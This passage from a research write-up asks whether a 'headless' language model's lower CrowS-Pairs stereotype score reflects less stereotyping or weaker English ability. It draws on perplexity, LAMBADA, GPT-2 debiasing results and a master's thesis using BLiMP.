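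### Differences in language ability

A lower stereotype score may also mean that a model is worse at English. Yahia and colleagues found that CrowS-Pairs scores and LAMBADA performance were correlated during OLMo 2 1B's training, at 0.89 to 0.96 depending on which checkpoints they included. However, this correlation is across checkpoints of a single model.

The two Pythia-410M runs that went wrong are more direct evidence. They had the same architecture, loss and source text as the other eight but became worse language models. They also had the two lowest CrowS-Pairs scores of the ten, 50.1% and 48.8%, which would usually be taken to mean that they were among the least biased models in the group. Failed training is a more likely explanation for these scores than a real reduction in stereotyping.

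It is unclear whether the headless model was better or worse at English than the conventional one. Its higher loss on held-out text probably corresponds to a perplexity of 26.7, which is 15% higher than the conventional model's 23.2. But the headless model did better on LAMBADA. The question-answering tests are also inconclusive. The headless model did better on most of them, but its 53.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is only slightly better than random guessing.

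The difference in LAMBADA performance is probably too small to matter for stereotyping. Yahia and colleagues measure LAMBADA performance as one divided by perplexity. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of Pythia 1B's training, this measure rose from 0.0007 to 0.0098, while the CrowS-Pairs score rose by 1.7 points. On the same scale, the headless model's advantage is about 0.0006 (0.0065 against 0.0059). If the relationship were the same in both models, this advantage would raise the stereotype score by about 0.1 points.

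It is harder to estimate how the worse result on held-out text would affect a stereotype score. Tests of bias-reduction methods by Meade and colleagues provide some evidence. The table shows perplexity and CrowS-Pairs gender scores for the original GPT-2 and five versions intended to be less biased.

| Version of GPT-2 | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs, gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.2 | 56.9% |
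| Scaling down words that the model considers likely in biased text | 31.9 | 56.1% |
| Further training on text with swapped gender words | 35.3 | 56.9% |
| Further training with more random dropout of internal values | 37.4 | 57.6% |
| Repeatedly removing gender information from the vectors | 42.5 | 53.4% |
| Removing a single gender direction from the vectors | 65.5 | 56.1% |

Every method made GPT-2 worse at predicting text, but the stereotype score did not fall proportionally. The version with the worst perplexity had more than double the original's, yet scored only 0.8 points lower on CrowS-Pairs. Training on swapped gender words raised perplexity by 17%, slightly more than the gap between the headless and conventional models, and left the score unchanged.

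So a moderate loss of language ability does not reliably lower the score, which weakens this explanation for the headless result. But the evidence is limited, because the gender category has only 262 pairs and a change of 0.8 points is just two of them. Each method was also meant to reduce bias, so the table doesn't show how much of any change came from debiasing and how much from worse prediction.

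By contrast, further training on swapped text lowered BERT's gender score by 1.1 points and improved its ability to predict text. Meade and colleagues think the improvement may come from the additional training on Wikipedia. A model's stereotype score can therefore fall without its language ability getting worse. If the headless model had been clearly better on held-out text as well as on LAMBADA, it would be easier to believe that its lower score reflected less stereotyping.

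### An independent test of headless training

For a master's thesis, van de Wouw retrained headless models on small collections of text and measured language ability and speed but not stereotyping, so the thesis neither confirms nor contradicts the CrowS-Pairs result. It does provide some independent evidence on whether headless training makes small models worse at English.

The left-to-right models in the thesis were based on Pythia-70M, like those in the original experiment, but were trained on only about 100 million words. Van de Wouw tested them on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark that resembles CrowS-Pairs in format. Each item has two nearly identical sentences, and the model should prefer the grammatical one. Both kinds of model chose correctly about 68% of the time, so there is no sign here that headless training makes a small left-to-right model much worse at grammar. Neither kind did adequately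 on GLUE.

The masked models trained on 10 million words differed more. On BLiMP, where guessing would score 50%, the conventional model scored 53.7% and the headless model 50.2%. The gap was much larger on gender agreement items, which test whether a pronoun such as "herself" matches the person it refers to. The conventional model got 68.8% of these right, and the headless model 44.9%.

A gap like that could affect a stereotype test, because a model that has not learned to connect a woman's name with "herself" may also fail to connect it with stereotypes about women, and so could score closer to 50% on gender items. Such a gap is unlikely to explain the original result, because the thesis found no comparable overall gap between its left-to-right models, and the model that Godey and colleagues tested was trained on about 300 billion tokens, counting repeats.
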